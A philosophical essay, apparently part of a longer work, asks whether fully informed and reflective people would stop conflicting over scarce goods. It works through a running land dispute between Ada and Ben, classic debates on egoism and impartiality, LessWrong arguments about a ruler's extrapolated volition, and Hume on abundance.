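These are demanding assumptions. Freeborn and colleagues point out that rational people can disagree more after seeing the same evidence when their beliefs about one thing depend on their beliefs about others. They discuss the 2018 Senate hearing at which Christine Blasey Ford and Brett Kavanaugh testified. Beforehand, 42% of Americans in a poll were unsure whom to believe. Days later only 22% were unsure, but 73% of Democrats believed Ford and 74% of Republicans believed Kavanaugh. This doesn't contradict Blackwell and Dubins, since the public saw one hearing, not an endless stream of evidence. Someone who learned all the relevant facts would know what had happened between the two witnesses and wouldn't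 have to guess from their testimony.

Real people's failure to agree is weak evidence about whether idealised people would agree. In debates on Reddit's Change My View forum, Freeborn and colleagues found that conceding points and showing empathy predicted that the original poster would change their mind, while appeals to logic and evidence weakly predicted that they would not. An idealised reasoner would presumably weigh the evidence just as well if someone presented it rudely.

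Wants don't appear in either theorem. Ada and Ben could assign the same probability to every claim about the plot, including claims about how each would feel with each possible boundary, and still both want the same ten metres.

### Shared values and limited attention

People who want the same things can also disagree about what should be done, because nobody has time to think everything through. *Bounded Morality* (Kanwal, Tran and Mineault, 2026) describes moral reasoning as a calculation done with limited resources. A person has to decide how much of the situation to represent (breadth) and how far ahead to trace the consequences (depth).

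They measure breadth, *b*, by counting the people or groups that someone distinguishes and the connections between them. Depth, *H*, is the number of steps ahead that the person looks. In their simplest model of the cost, someone with a budget *B* must satisfy

α*b* + β*bH*<sup>*p*</sup> ≤ *B*,

where α and β are positive constants and *p* is at least 1. The first term is the cost of keeping everybody in mind, and the second is the cost of working out what happens to them. A person who considers more people therefore cannot look as far ahead. Two people with identical values may spend the same budget differently and recommend different things.

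Their worked example is a small online network with two extremists, two moderates, and one person who connects the two pairs. A moderator can sanction people, which reduces their extremism at once but leaves them resentful. Everybody agrees that the aim is less polarisation and division over time. They disagree only about whether to sanction the connector as well as the extremists.

| Steps considered | Score if only the extremists are sanctioned | Score if the connector is sanctioned too |
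|---|---|---|
| 2 | −0.297 | −0.088 |
| 10 | −0.581 | −0.715 |
| No limit | −0.634 | −0.955 |

A moderator who looks two steps ahead would sanction the connector, because this quickly stops extremism from reaching the moderates. One who looks ten steps ahead would leave the connector alone, because resentment at the sanction would spread from that person through the whole network. A moderator who considers too few options can also make the mistake of sanctioning the connector. If they group the connector with the extremists, they have to treat all three alike and never consider the better option.

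The numbers depend on the parameters that Kanwal and colleagues chose, so they show that such disagreements are possible, not that they are common. But the mechanism is plausible, and it is a specific source of disagreement that reflection could remove. If both moderators had unlimited time, they would make the same decision, and neither would have to give up any value.

Some of Ada and Ben's dispute over the promise might be like this. Perhaps both want promises in the family to be reliable, but Ada has thought only about this plot, while Ben has thought about what their own children will expect from them. But Kanwal and colleagues grant that ethical disagreement can also come from different views of what makes people's lives go well. Their model also has everyone use the same measure of how well things are going. If Ada and Ben each counted their own welfare ten times as heavily as the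 other's, they could still recommend different boundaries however far ahead they looked.

### Would fully rational people want the same things?

The philosopher Michael Smith expects reflection to make people's desires converge, as well as their beliefs. In *The Moral Problem* (1994), he argues that a person has a reason to do something in certain circumstances if a fully rational version of them would want them to do it in those circumstances. A fully rational person has all the relevant true beliefs and no false ones, and deliberates well. For Smith, deliberating well includes trying to make one's desires more coherent and unified, which can mean acquiring new desires and losing old ones.

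Smith goes further and claims that when people talk about reasons, they assume that all fully rational people would have the same desires about what to do in any given circumstances. If that assumption is false, there are no reasons of the kind they are talking about. One of his arguments is that if fully rational people's desires could differ, what anyone has reason to do would be arbitrary, because it would depend on the desires they happened to start with. Another is that moral argument has sometimes produced agreement where people were once deeply divided, as over slavery.

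On Smith's view, rational people can still order different drinks. If one person prefers wine and another prefers beer, only the first has a reason to go to a bar with excellent wine and terrible beer. Smith treats their tastes as part of their circumstances, so they can agree about what someone with either taste should do.

If Ada's and Ben's desires converged, they might both want the same outcome, such as a particular boundary, which would settle their dispute over the land. But they might instead each want the land for themselves, as the two kings each wanted to rule Milan, and then the dispute would remain.

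| What they converge on | What Ada wants | What Ben wants | Can both get it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same outcome | Ada gets the slope and Ben gets the shore | Ada gets the slope and Ben gets the shore | Yes |
| The same self-directed want, to have as much land as possible | Ada has as much as possible | Ben has as much as possible | No |
| The same self-directed want, to take no more than half | Ada takes no more than half | Ben takes no more than half | Yes |

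In the second row, Ada and Ben are in the same position as the kings, and convergence leaves their conflict unchanged. Smith's claim is about what to do in the circumstances people might face, which fits people wanting the same thing for themselves at least as well as it fits them wanting the same outcome. His claim could therefore be true even if reflection ended no disputes over land.

In *Convergence and Compromise* (2025), a Forethought essay on whether people in the future will come to share the same values, William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse observe that people have preferences "indexical to them", such as wanting to avoid starvation themselves much more than they want people in general to avoid it. Two people who both have this preference are in conflict if there is only one ration between them.

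MacAskill and Moorhouse expect future people to have extremely capable AI advisers, and so to make far fewer factual mistakes. They doubt that this would make everyone care about the same things. Two self-interested people could each use their advisers to get more for themselves, and neither would care whether the advisers agreed about what is good overall.

Other philosophers doubt that desires would converge even in Smith's sense. Allan Gibbard imagined a perfectly coherent Caligula, who wants above all to make other people suffer and whose other desires all fit this aim. Caligula has made no factual or logical mistake that anyone can point to. David Enoch, among others, has questioned whether making desires coherent would make them converge, since many quite different sets of desires may be equally coherent.

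MacAskill and Moorhouse add that reflection itself involves many choices, including how much weight to give one's first intuitions and how far to depart from them. They compare it to walking, where people who set off from the same spot in different directions are still close together after ten metres but may be very far apart after a hundred miles. If the comparison holds, the agreement people have reached so far is poor evidence that more reflection would produce more agreement.

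Smith has a reasonable reply to the first of these objections. It is hard to describe Caligula's desires in enough detail to be sure that they are coherent. He presumably minds his own pain, and he might have trouble explaining why his own pain matters but other people's is welcome. So we cannot know in advance that argument would fail to move him. But this shows only that convergence is possible, and Smith needs every rational person to converge, whatever desires they start with.

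His best reply about conflict is in the third row of the table. Ada's circumstances include Ben's wanting the land as much as she does. Perhaps any fully rational person in such circumstances would want only a fair share. Ada and Ben could then have the same self-directed want without conflict. This reply needs an argument that reason favours modest wants over greedy ones, because fully rational people could just as well converge on greedy ones.

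### When further facts change nothing

In practice, nobody can give Ada and Ben all the relevant facts. But attitudes often rest on beliefs, as Stevenson noticed, so new facts can change what each of them demands. This step is complete when further facts change neither party's demand.

Ada and Ben stop arguing about the water after a laboratory tests the well. A soil survey shows that the trees will do best on the slope, so Ada trades her claim to half the shore for Ben's half of the slope. She then asks for a strip along the water as well. Ben explains that the strip is worth three times as much to him as to her. She believes him, and he knows why she wants it, but both still want the strip.

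It helps to ask each of them what they could learn that would make them want less. If Ben says he would give up the strip if it floods, they should check the flood records before concluding anything. If he says nothing would change his mind, he may have thought it through or may just be stubborn, so it is worth asking again when he is calmer. The answer is always provisional, because a fact nobody has thought of might still matter.

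What people demand can also differ from what they want. Ben may refuse to compromise because he thinks Ada will give in first. Or he may hear that she cannot afford a lawyer and ask for another 500 square metres. His demand has changed, but he wanted the extra land all along.

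## Whether fully reflective people would stop favouring themselves

Ada and Ben both want the last strip of shore, even though they agree about the water, the soil and how much each of them wants it. Reflection could end this conflict only if favouring oneself is a mistake. If it is, people who reasoned without error would stop favouring themselves, and Ada would want the strip to go wherever it would do the most good.

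Philosophers have mostly tested this idea on egoism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Egoism* (2002) entry separates ethical egoism, the view that a person morally ought to do whatever is best for himself, from rational egoism, the view that this is what he has reason to do. Ada is not an egoist, since she would jump into the lake to save Ben from drowning. But the arguments against egoism are the best-developed objections to putting oneself first, and some would apply to her too.

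### Sidgwick and the point of view of the universe

In *Methods of Ethics*, Sidgwick imagines an egoist who says that his own happiness is good both for him and "from the point of view of the Universe". Sidgwick replies that, from that point of view, one person's happiness cannot matter more than another's equal happiness. So if the egoist ought to pursue his own happiness because it is good in this sense, he ought to pursue other people's too. He ends up a utilitarian, someone who aims at the greatest total happiness.

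This argument works against people who defend their wants by saying the world would be better if they got their way. If Ada said it would be good for her to have the strip, Ben could ask why that would be better than his having it. She would have trouble answering, because he values it three times as much as she does.

But Sidgwick saw that an egoist need not say anything of the kind. If he says only that he ought to take his own happiness as his ultimate end, "there seems no opening for any line of reasoning" that would make him a utilitarian. One can still show him that being honest and kind will usually make him happier, but that teaches him a new means to his own happiness without changing his end. Sidgwick repeats the point in the book's concluding chapter.

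Sidgwick took this egoist seriously because he thought the distinction between one individual and another was "real and fundamental". The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy objects that utilitarians also know that people are distinct, and that this fact alone doesn't show that it should affect what anyone aims at. This is a fair objection to egoism as a positive view, but it doesn't help to convert the egoist, because Sidgwick claimed only that nobody could prove the distinction unimportant.

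Lewis's account of self-directed wants shows how someone can escape Sidgwick's argument. Ada wants to have the strip. The argument applies only if she turns that want into a claim about which state of the world is best, and she can decline to do so.

### Moore's charge that egoism contradicts itself

In the chapter *Hedonism* of *Principia Ethica* (1903), G. E. Moore thought that Sidgwick had been too lenient with the egoist. Moore asked what it could mean to call something good "for" a particular person. He argued that a man has reason to pursue his own happiness only if it is good in itself. In that case it is part of what is good universally, and everyone else has as much reason to pursue it as he does, so far as they are able and have nothing better to pursue.

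Moore considered several meanings of "good for him", such as that the man alone will possess the thing, or that he wants it. He argued that each one either relies on the idea of universal good or gives the man no reason to act. An egoist who calls his own happiness his ultimate end must therefore mean that it is the only good thing. Since he says the same of everyone else's happiness, he has to hold that "an immense number of different things are, each of them, the sole good".

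C. D. Broad, in *Certain Features in Moore's Ethical Doctrines* (1942), replied that Moore had assumed there is one state of affairs at which everybody ought to aim. Broad's egoist rejects this assumption. She grants that Ben's pleasures are exactly as good as hers, but thinks that she has a duty to produce good experiences in herself and that Ben has a duty to produce them in himself. There are then as many ultimate ends as there are people. Broad pointed out that an argument like Moore's would also refute the extreme altruist's view that each person ought to serve everyone except himself, which may be foolish but isn't self-contradictory.

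Broad defended the consistency of egoism, but not egoism itself, which he said common sense would reject as grossly immoral. His defence succeeds. An egoist who follows him has to reject Sidgwick's axiom that a rational being aims at good generally, but she never accepted it anyway.

Something close to Moore's argument is more persuasive about pain. On a view that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy traces to Thomas Nagel among others, I have a reason to relieve my pain because of how bad it feels, not because it is mine. If so, I have a reason to relieve other people's pain as well. Suppose Ada and Ben both had a toothache and there was one painkiller left. Ada might be moved by the thought that Ben's tooth hurt more. The argument seems harder to apply to the orchard, because part of what Ada wants is to grow the trees herself.

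### One seat at the hockey game

Kurt Baier, in *The Moral Point of View* (1958), imagined two candidates for a presidency, B and K. Each would benefit from winning, and so from having the other killed. If everyone ought to do what is in his own interest, then B ought to kill K, K ought to stop him, and each does wrong if he fails. Baier thought this was absurd, because we need a morality precisely to settle conflicts of interest.

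In *Ultimate Principles and Ethical Egoism* (1957), Brian Medlin attacks the egoist's attitudes. He argues that someone who says that everyone ought to look after himself is expressing a wish to come out on top, but also a wish for Tom to come out on top, and another for Dick to. Nobody can coherently want all of these at once.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy discusses both worries with a milder case. A and B would each benefit from going to a hockey game, but only one seat remains. Egoism seems to imply that both should take it, which is impossible. The egoist can answer that he advises A to go and advises B to go, but has no view about how good it would be for both to go, because he doesn't rank outcomes from a neutral standpoint.

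Jesse Kalin replied to Medlin's kind of objection in *In Defense of Egoism* (1970). He argued that thinking somebody ought to do something is different from wanting him to do it, as competitive games show. A chess player may see that her opponent ought to move his bishop and hope that he doesn't notice. Her belief that it would be a good move for him is compatible with her wanting to win.

Baier's objection is stronger if the egoist claims to offer a morality. Perhaps any morality must give people with conflicting interests one ranking that they can all follow, and egoism doesn't. But the egoist can drop the word "moral" and talk only of what people have reason to do. He can then no longer justify himself to the person he has beaten to the seat, or blame that person for trying to beat him. He would also be unwise to teach his opinions to others, just as a chess player would be unwise to tell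 his opponent about a good bishop move. None of this shows that he has made an error. Baier's two candidates could follow Baier's whole argument, agree that egoism will never settle which of them becomes president, and both still want the job.

*Egoism and the Structure of Practical Reasoning*, a 1985 dissertation, argues that Kalin's egoist fails by Kalin's own standards because he lacks objectivity. It draws on Nagel's *The Possibility of Altruism* (1970), which argued, roughly, that someone who sees himself as one person among others, all equally real, must be able to recognise his reasons from an impersonal standpoint as well as from his own. The chess player partly meets this requirement, since she can see impersonally that each player has a reason to try to win. She has no impersonal reason to prefer her own victory, but it isn't obvious why she needs one. Nagel later accepted that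 some reasons hold only for particular people.

### Is it arbitrary to favour oneself?

If someone said that we should promote only the welfare of blue-eyed people, we would ask what was so special about blue eyes. An egoist favours a single person, so it seems fair to ask what is so special about him. He might say that he just happens to prefer his own welfare, but we wouldn't accept that answer from someone who just happened to prefer blue eyes. His better reply is that "because it will make me better off" usually sounds like a complete answer, while "because they have blue eyes" does not. We do talk this way, but an opponent could say that this is because we are all biased in our own favour.

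Sidgwick noticed that one can similarly ask the egoist why he should give up a pleasure today for a greater one next year. If Hume was right that the self is only a connected series of feelings, it is unclear why one part of the series should care about another part more than about somebody else's series.

Derek Parfit developed this challenge in *Reasons and Persons* (1984), partly with a thought experiment about brain transplants. Suppose surgeons put half of my brain into one body and half into another, and both people who wake up have my memories and goals. They cannot both be me, since they are two different people, but it would be reasonable for me to care about both in the way I care about my own future. So perhaps psychological connection, rather than identity, justifies that care. Ada has only weak psychological connections with the old woman who will pick her apples in forty years.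 If Parfit is right, she may have less reason than she thought to insist on the strip for that woman's sake.

This is one of the few arguments against egoism that might reveal a factual error, a false belief about what a person is. But it would move Ada only part of the way towards impartiality. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, some people care specially about distant future selves to whom they are linked only indirectly, by a chain of overlapping connections, and it is hard to show that they are wrong. And even if Ada came to care less about herself at eighty, she wouldn't necessarily care more about Ben.

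In *The Decline of Egoism* (2022), Robert Shaver credits a simpler argument with driving egoism out of philosophy. H. A. Prichard and his successors argued that people have basic reasons for action besides their own interest. If a child is drowning, her danger is a reason to pull her out, whatever the rescuer gets from it. Most people will find this convincing, but it refutes only the claim that self-interest is the *only* basic reason. Ada can accept this argument and still give her own interests extra weight.

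How much extra weight it takes to produce a conflict depends on what is at stake. Suppose the strip is worth *u* to Ada and *v* to Ben, on a scale that lets us compare the two, and that each counts the other's gains at a fraction *w* of his or her own. Ada wants the strip for herself if *u* > *wv*. Ben wants it for himself if *v* > *wu*. Both are true when

*w* < *u*/*v* < 1/*w*.

If *w* is 0, Ada and Ben are both egoists and clash over everything that both can use. If *w* is 1/4, they still clash over the strip, which is worth a third as much to Ada as to Ben. If *w* is 1/2, they clash only over things worth between half as much and twice as much to Ada as to Ben, so she would let him have the strip. The clashes disappear completely only when *w* reaches 1 and each counts the other equally. An argument could therefore make Ada and Ben much less selfish without ending all their clashes.

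Reflection might also make some people impartial simply because they already want to be, which wouldn't prove that partiality is a mistake. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith quotes the AI researcher Nate Soares, who says he cares more about the people close to him, but disapproves of caring more about some people because of an accident of time and space, and cares about resolving such inconsistencies. Idealised reflection removes desires that a person would disown, so it might remove some of Soares's partiality. It might equally lead him to stop disapproving of that partiality.

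Carlsmith asks why somebody who thinks there are no moral facts should worry about consistency. A scientist has to, because the world cannot be inconsistent, but a person who is only deciding what to do could ignore inconsistency. Carlsmith thinks a taste for consistency doesn't fully answer this, because it would have to be weighed against other tastes, so someone who liked land more than consistency would keep the land.

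### Ways of making people impartial

Other philosophers have secured agreement between people by imagining an impartial judge, or a way of choosing that prevents people from favouring themselves. For each device, we can look for the step that removes Ada and Ben's conflict and ask whether that step corrects a mistake.

Roderick Firth, in *Ethical Absolutism and the Ideal Observer* (1952), proposed that to call an act right is to say that an ideal observer would react to it in a certain way. The observer knows all the non-moral facts, can imagine everything vividly, and is disinterested, dispassionate and consistent, but is otherwise a normal person. Much of this list is familiar from idealised reflection, but the conflict disappears because the observer is disinterested. Firth meant that the observer has no interests that can be described only with a proper name or a word like "I" or "my",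 which rules out wanting the strip for oneself.

Suppose Ada and Ben each ask what the ideal observer would approve of, and both get the answer that Ben should have the strip. The observer isn't just Ada with her errors corrected, because Firth has also removed the desire that put her in conflict with Ben. Firth was only explaining what "right" means, and didn't claim that a well-informed Ada would want whatever the observer approved of.

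In *A Theory of Justice* (1971), John Rawls imagined people choosing the basic principles of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their class, talents, sex, or what they value in life. Each still tries to do as well as possible for himself, but the conflict disappears because they don't know who they are. No one can tailor the principles to his own advantage, and any argument that persuades one of them will persuade them all.

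Suppose Ada and Ben had to allocate the strip without knowing which of them was which. If the strip is worth 1 to Ada and 3 to Ben, and each has an even chance of being either, then giving it to Ben is worth 3/2 to each of them on average, and giving it to Ada is worth 1/2. Both would vote to give it to Ben. Rawls rejected this sort of averaging and thought that people behind the veil of ignorance would protect whoever ended up worst off. Once Ada finds out that she is Ada, she wants the strip again.

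Rawls's veil of ignorance takes knowledge away. People behind it, like Lewis's two gods, don't know which individual they are, though unlike the gods they are also ignorant of much else. Idealised reflection instead gives people all the relevant facts, including who they are. So the veil cannot be correcting an error of fact, and Rawls didn't say that it was. He used it because he thought it unfair for accidents of birth to influence the choice of principles.

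In *The Incompleat Egoist*, David Gauthier draws a related contrast between Rawls and himself. Rawls uses principles of rational choice to work out what justice is, whereas Gauthier tries to develop morality as part of the theory of rational choice. If Gauthier's project succeeded, it would give even a selfish person a reason to be moral. Even if Rawls's argument were entirely correct about justice, a selfish person could still ask why he should be just.

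R. M. Hare's method, developed in *Freedom and Reason* (1963) and *Moral Thinking* (1981), comes closest to correcting people's tendency to favour themselves. In one of his examples, a driver wants to park where someone has left a bicycle, and the cyclist would mildly prefer him not to move it. Before the driver can say that he ought to move it, he has to imagine being the cyclist, with the cyclist's preferences. Hare claimed that anyone who fully understands what it is like to have those preferences will acquire equally strong preferences about what should happen to him if he were in that position. The driver then has both sets of preferences and can choose between them as he would between two conflicting wants of his own, by following the stronger. Since his wish to park is stronger, he ought to move the bicycle.

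If Ada does this, she may well find that she had underestimated how much Ben wants the strip. Correcting that mistake doesn't remove the conflict, because Ada could want to have the strip as things are and also want to have it if she were in Ben's place. These wants are consistent, since they are about different situations. The conflict disappears only when Hare requires her to make one prescription for both situations, which forces her to choose between the two wants. He thought this requirement follows from the meaning of "ought", but admitted that someone could avoid it by making no moral judgements. Sidgwick left the egoist much the same way out.

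All three devices can help people who already want to be fair but aren't sure what fairness requires. If Ada wants the strip to go to whoever has the better claim, it helps to ask how she would have voted without knowing her own name. But if she only wants the strip for herself, the devices substitute a different aim, which reflection has not yet given her a reason to adopt.

### Agreeing about which position is best

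Harsanyi suggested that people could also agree about how good it is to be in each person's position. As Adler (2014) explains in *Extended Preferences and Interpersonal Comparisons*, an ordinary preference ranks outcomes, while an extended preference ranks pairs of an outcome and a person, such as "Ben gets the strip, and I am Ben". To form one, Ada imagines having Ben's circumstances and tastes, and asks whether she would rather have those or somebody else's. Harsanyi assumed that everyone who did this would arrive at the same ranking.

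Suppose that he was right, and that Ada and Ben both rank the four possible positions like this.

| Rank | Position |
|---|---|
| 1 | Being Ben, with the strip |
| 2 | Being Ada, with the strip |
| 3 | Being Ada, without the strip |
| 4 | Being Ben, without the strip |

Ada and Ben agree completely about how well off each of them would be. But Ada can only be Ada, so she is choosing between the second position and the third, and she wants the strip. Ben is choosing between the first and the fourth, and he wants it too. The shared ranking shows how much is at stake for each of them, but it doesn't give them a shared aim.

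To get one, Harsanyi needed a further step, in which a person judges as if she had an equal chance of being anyone. He used this step in his argument for adding up everyone's utilities. If Ben gets the strip, a person judging this way has an even chance of the first or the third position. If Ada gets it, the person has an even chance of the second or the fourth, which is worse. So Ada and Ben would both now give it to Ben. Here too, the conflict disappears only when they each set aside their knowledge of who they are.

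Adler also doubts that the shared ranking is possible. Some attributes may be essential to a person. If nobody born in the twelfth century could have been Ada, then she cannot truly imagine being a medieval peasant. People may also rank positions for reasons unrelated to how well off anyone is. Ada might prefer being an honest pauper to being a rich swindler because she disapproves of swindling, not because she thinks the pauper has the better life. Adler proposes basing comparisons on sympathy, or concern for the other person, instead of on imagining being that person. He allows that sympathetic people may rank lives differently, so if he is right, Ada and Ben might not even agree about the table.

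### Parents and children

So far the conflict has come from people wanting things for themselves, but it can also arise when they want things for others. Suppose Ada wants the strip for her daughter, Ben wants it for his son, and neither cares about having it personally. They are still opposed even though they are no longer selfish.

Broad thought that ordinary morality has this structure, and called it "self-referential altruism". Most people believe they owe more to their own parents, children, friends and benefactors than to strangers. They believe the special relationship is itself the reason, not just that families are an efficient way of looking after everybody. In Broad's account, by common-sense standards, a person should give up a good deal of his own well-being for a moderate benefit to his children, but needn't give up nearly as much for a stranger.

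Parfit calls principles of this kind "agent-relative" because they give different people different aims. If everyone ought to look after his own children, Ada's aim is that her daughter does well and Ben's is that his son does. They accept the same principle word for word, just as Francis and Charles each wanted Milan for himself.

In *Reasons and Persons*, Parfit describes cases in which parents who all follow this principle do worse by it. Two parents who cannot communicate can each either give their own child some benefit or enable the other parent's child to have a greater one. If the smaller benefit is worth 1 and the greater is worth 2, the results are as follows.

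| | Ben helps his son | Ben helps Ada's daughter |
|---|---|---|
| **Ada helps her daughter** | Daughter 1, son 1 | Daughter 3, son 0 |
| **Ada helps Ben's son** | Daughter 0, son 3 | Daughter 2, son 2 |

Whatever Ben does, Ada's daughter gets 1 more if Ada helps her, and the same goes for Ben and his son. So if both parents do what their special duties seem to require, each child gets 1, when each could have had 2. Parfit concluded that common-sense morality should be revised for cases like this, so that each parent helps the other's child.

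Reflective parents may well accept that revision, because each child gains from it. But suppose Ada and Ben each have a sick child, and there is only one dose of medicine. No arrangement makes both children better off, and Parfit's argument gives neither parent a reason to let the other have the dose. They may understand each other perfectly and still compete for it. Ada would try to get the dose before Ben, even though she would think less of him if he didn't try to get it for his son.

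One could reply that a parent's duty is only to compete fairly, so both could accept a coin toss. Many parents would accept one. They would then agree on how to settle the conflict, but each would still hope to win.

Parents' partiality toward their children is harder for reflection to remove than selfishness, because people are less likely to disown it. Someone who reflects on his greed may become ashamed of it, but very few parents who think carefully about their children decide they ought to care less about them. A parent whom reflection makes less selfish may even compete harder for his children, since he now minds less about what he sacrifices.

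### Would a cruel ruler's extrapolated wishes be kind?

People on the online forum LessWrong, where Yudkowsky's ideas are well known, have recently argued about a more extreme case. They asked what would happen if a powerful AI carried out the extrapolated volition of a single ruler. (They often call this the ruler's "CEV", although the "coherent" in Yudkowsky's term refers mainly to combining many people's wishes.)

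Oliver Habryka (2026), in *Vladimir Putin's CEV is probably not that bad*, argues that most people, including most we call evil, would want a world full of flourishing beings once they were wiser, better informed and free of threats. He claims that the traits that make someone a dictator are weak evidence about what that person would want after a great deal of thought. Dictators have to bribe allies and crush rivals to stay in power, whatever they would personally like, and wouldn't need to if nobody could overthrow them. They also have friends, people they love and a sense of beauty. Habryka thinks rulers are selected much more for competence than for cruelty. He doesn't claim that all minds converge, and accepts that even humans may end up far apart.

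Habryka considers a ruler who hates someone, say Bob, and would torture him forever. He agrees this would be terrible for Bob. But he thinks it would outweigh the good in the rest of the future only if the ruler kept creating new victims, and that very few people would want that on reflection.

Thane Ruthenis replied in a comment that plenty of people enjoy having power over others for its own sake, and that some enjoy having a group it is acceptable to be cruel to. Such people would want victims, and it isn't clear that they would disown that want. Another commenter suggested that a sadist may only want the feeling of domination, which a machine could give him without a victim. Habryka was sceptical of this defence, although it would have helped his case, because the same reasoning would imply that every want is a want for a feeling.

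Someone else described a person whose hatred of Bob is never satisfied. This person would see that reflection might soften his hatred and that Bob would then suffer less, so he would arrange his reflection to preserve the hatred. Habryka thinks such hatred is a compulsion that people would want to be rid of. His critic replied that some would, but that others regard the hatred as part of who they are.

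A follow-up post, *Many individual CEVs are probably quite bad* (2026), similarly argues that the order of events matters. It imagines Hitler gaining both perfect knowledge and the power to alter his own mind. If he gains the knowledge first, he learns that he was wrong to blame the Jews for Germany's troubles, and his hatred may go away. If he gains the power first, he may worry that his values will drift, and fix his Nazi ideals so firmly that no later discovery can change them. The post gives a guess of 5% to 50% for the share of people who would still want others to suffer after reflection. It adds that people who don't care about others would see no reason to make themselves care.

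Commenters disputed both the example and the estimate. One argued that if Hitler hated Jews because of false beliefs about what they did, it would make no sense for him to preserve the hatred for its own sake. Another thought that asking a trustworthy superintelligent adviser before altering oneself would prevent most such blunders, and put the share of people with more sadism than empathy at about 1%. A third pointed out that Yudkowsky's proposal was supposed to consider every way a person's reflection might go, not just one order of events. The third commenter is right about the proposal, but considering every path would leave Hitler with no single extrapolated volition on the matter, so one could not say that his reflective wishes were kind.

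Nobody in the debate has good evidence for these percentages, and nobody can run the experiment. Habryka puts the chance that Putin has an active preference for torture at about 3%, and says that stories of monstrous enemy leaders often turn out to be propaganda. That is a good reason to distrust the stories, but it is little evidence of how a mind would change over centuries of reflection. Zach Stein-Perlman raises a more ordinary worry, that a ruler with this much power would never reflect on his values. Habryka answers that a competent ruler would want to be smarter and would have a very long time to think. But a ruler could become much better at getting what he wants without ever asking whether he should want it.

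In a conflict over scarce things, indifference matters more than cruelty. One commenter mainly feared a ruler who doesn't care about some group and still wouldn't after learning everything there is to know. Habryka replies that such a ruler would have no reason to create beings he doesn't care about. That is less reassuring for people who already exist and are using something he wants.

Even if Habryka is right, he has argued only that the ruler would be kind, and a kind ruler may still keep the best of everything for himself and his friends. Habryka says he would be worse off if Putin's values were extrapolated than if his own were. Putin would presumably say the same about Habryka's values, and neither would be mistaken.

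## Which goods stay scarce when resources are abundant

Ada and Ben are quarrelling over the last strip of shore partly because there is so little of it. If they had miles of shoreline, they might stop quarrelling without either becoming less selfish. That would be useful, because arguments against putting oneself first don't persuade everyone.

### Hume on plenty and generosity

David Hume, in *Of Justice* (1751), argued that people need rules of property only because goods are limited and people favour themselves and their friends. He tested this by changing one condition at a time. He first supposed that nature gave everyone all the external goods they could wish for, with no work and no risk of running out. Nobody would then bother to claim things as property, because anyone whose object was taken could pick up another just as good. Hume thought ordinary life already showed this, since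 people leave air in common, and where land is plentiful and water is scarce, they may own the water but not the land.

Hume then supposed that goods stayed as scarce as they are, but that everyone cared as much about other people's interests as about their own. (In the formula for Ada and Ben's clashes, *w* is 1 here.) Nobody would need contracts or boundary stones. Hume thought that loving families come close to this, and that zealots who tried to hold all their goods in common gave up only when selfishness returned. Fully generous people would still have to work out who most needed the last loaf, but they would all want that person to have it.

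Hume's first supposition doesn't require people's motives to change, but it works only for goods that people can replace. His imaginary owner doesn't mind losing an object because the next one is "equally valuable", which is true of a loaf of bread but not of a wedding ring. Hume also made only external goods abundant. He imagined people enjoying conversation and friendship, but didn't ask what would happen if two of them wanted the same friend. In an earlier version of the argument, printed in *Justice and Property*, he wrote of the "perfect abundance of every thing", but no quantity of resources could supply that, because a city can have only one mayor however rich it is.

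Sarma (2017), in *Brief Notes on Hard Takeoff, Value Alignment, and Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, applied similar reasoning to AI systems designed to act on human values. Such systems need to find an outcome that satisfies everyone, but they needn't make people agree about everything, since people with different preferences often live together without conflict. Whether such an outcome exists depends partly on the physical resources available. If two people each want at least one apple, they have no conflict if there are two apples, but they may well conflict if there is only one.

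The example works because each person wants "at least one" apple and is content after that. If each wanted as many apples as possible, adding a second apple would not end the conflict.

### How a larger total changes the stakes

Suppose Ada and Ben split 2 hectares of land equally. Ada could raise her share to three quarters, which would give her 1.5 hectares. If they had 200 hectares, the same change would take her from 100 to 150. How much the change benefits her depends on how the value of land to her grows with the amount she has, *c*.

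| Value to Ada of *c* hectares | Gain when the total is 2 | Gain when the total is 200 |
|---|---|---|
| *c*/(*c* + 1) | 0.60 − 0.50 = 0.10 | 0.993 − 0.990 = 0.003 |
| ln *c* | 0.405 | 0.405 |
| *c* | 0.5 | 50 |

If the value is *c*/(*c* + 1), it stays below 1 however much land Ada has. With 100 hectares, she already has nearly all the value that land can give her, and the larger share is worth only about a thirtieth of what it was worth on the small estate. If the worry and lost sleep of going to court would reduce the value she gets by 0.01, she would sue over the small estate but not the large one, even if she were sure to win.

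If the value is logarithmic, she would sue over both. Moving from half to three quarters multiplies her land by 1.5 whatever the total, so it always adds ln 1.5, or about 0.405. Logarithmic value does have diminishing returns, since the second hectare adds 0.69 and the hundredth adds only 0.01. But returns have to diminish faster than that for abundance to reduce conflict over shares.

If every hectare is worth as much as the last, the stakes grow a hundredfold along with the estate.

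It also matters whether people are fighting over a share or a fixed amount. Suppose Ada wanted only an extra half hectare, however large the estate was. Her logarithmic gain from it would fall from 0.405 to 0.005 as the estate grew, and she would no longer sue. If value were proportional to land, the half hectare would be worth as much to her as before. So we can rely on abundance to reduce conflict only over wants that can be sated.

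### Would very rich people want less for themselves?

Perhaps most selfish wants can be fully satisfied. In their Forethought essay, MacAskill and Moorhouse consider a future in which advanced AI has made the people who run society millions of times richer than people today. Most people care about themselves and, at least slightly, about making the world better. Spending on selfish wants usually has steeply diminishing returns, while the returns to altruistic spending diminish more slowly. For example, someone with nine houses gains little from another, but a tenth hospital may still save many lives. So as people get richer, they should spend a larger share of each extra pound on others.

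Forethought's *Better Futures*, the series that includes the essay, represents such a person with the formula

*U*(*x*, *y*) = *f*(*x*) + *y*,

where *x* is what she spends on herself, *y* is what she spends on others, and *f* rises more and more slowly. Suppose Ada's *f*(*x*) is 10 ln *x*, with *x* in millions of pounds. An extra million for herself is then worth about 10/*x*, and an extra million for others is always worth 1, so she spends 10 million on herself and gives away anything beyond that. If she has 5 million, she gives nothing. If she has 1,000 million, she gives away 99% of it, although she cares no more about other people than she did before.

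Besides charity, *y* could be anything for which each extra unit is worth as much as the last. MacAskill and Moorhouse give several selfish examples. Someone might think 2,000 years of bliss twice as good as 1,000, or value 2,000 blissful copies of himself twice as much as 1,000. Others might collect galaxies, or want ever more shrines to themselves. A very rich person with a desire like this would spend nearly everything on it. He might seem easy to satisfy while he was poor, because he was still buying food and shelter, and become a much more dangerous rival once he had enough of both.

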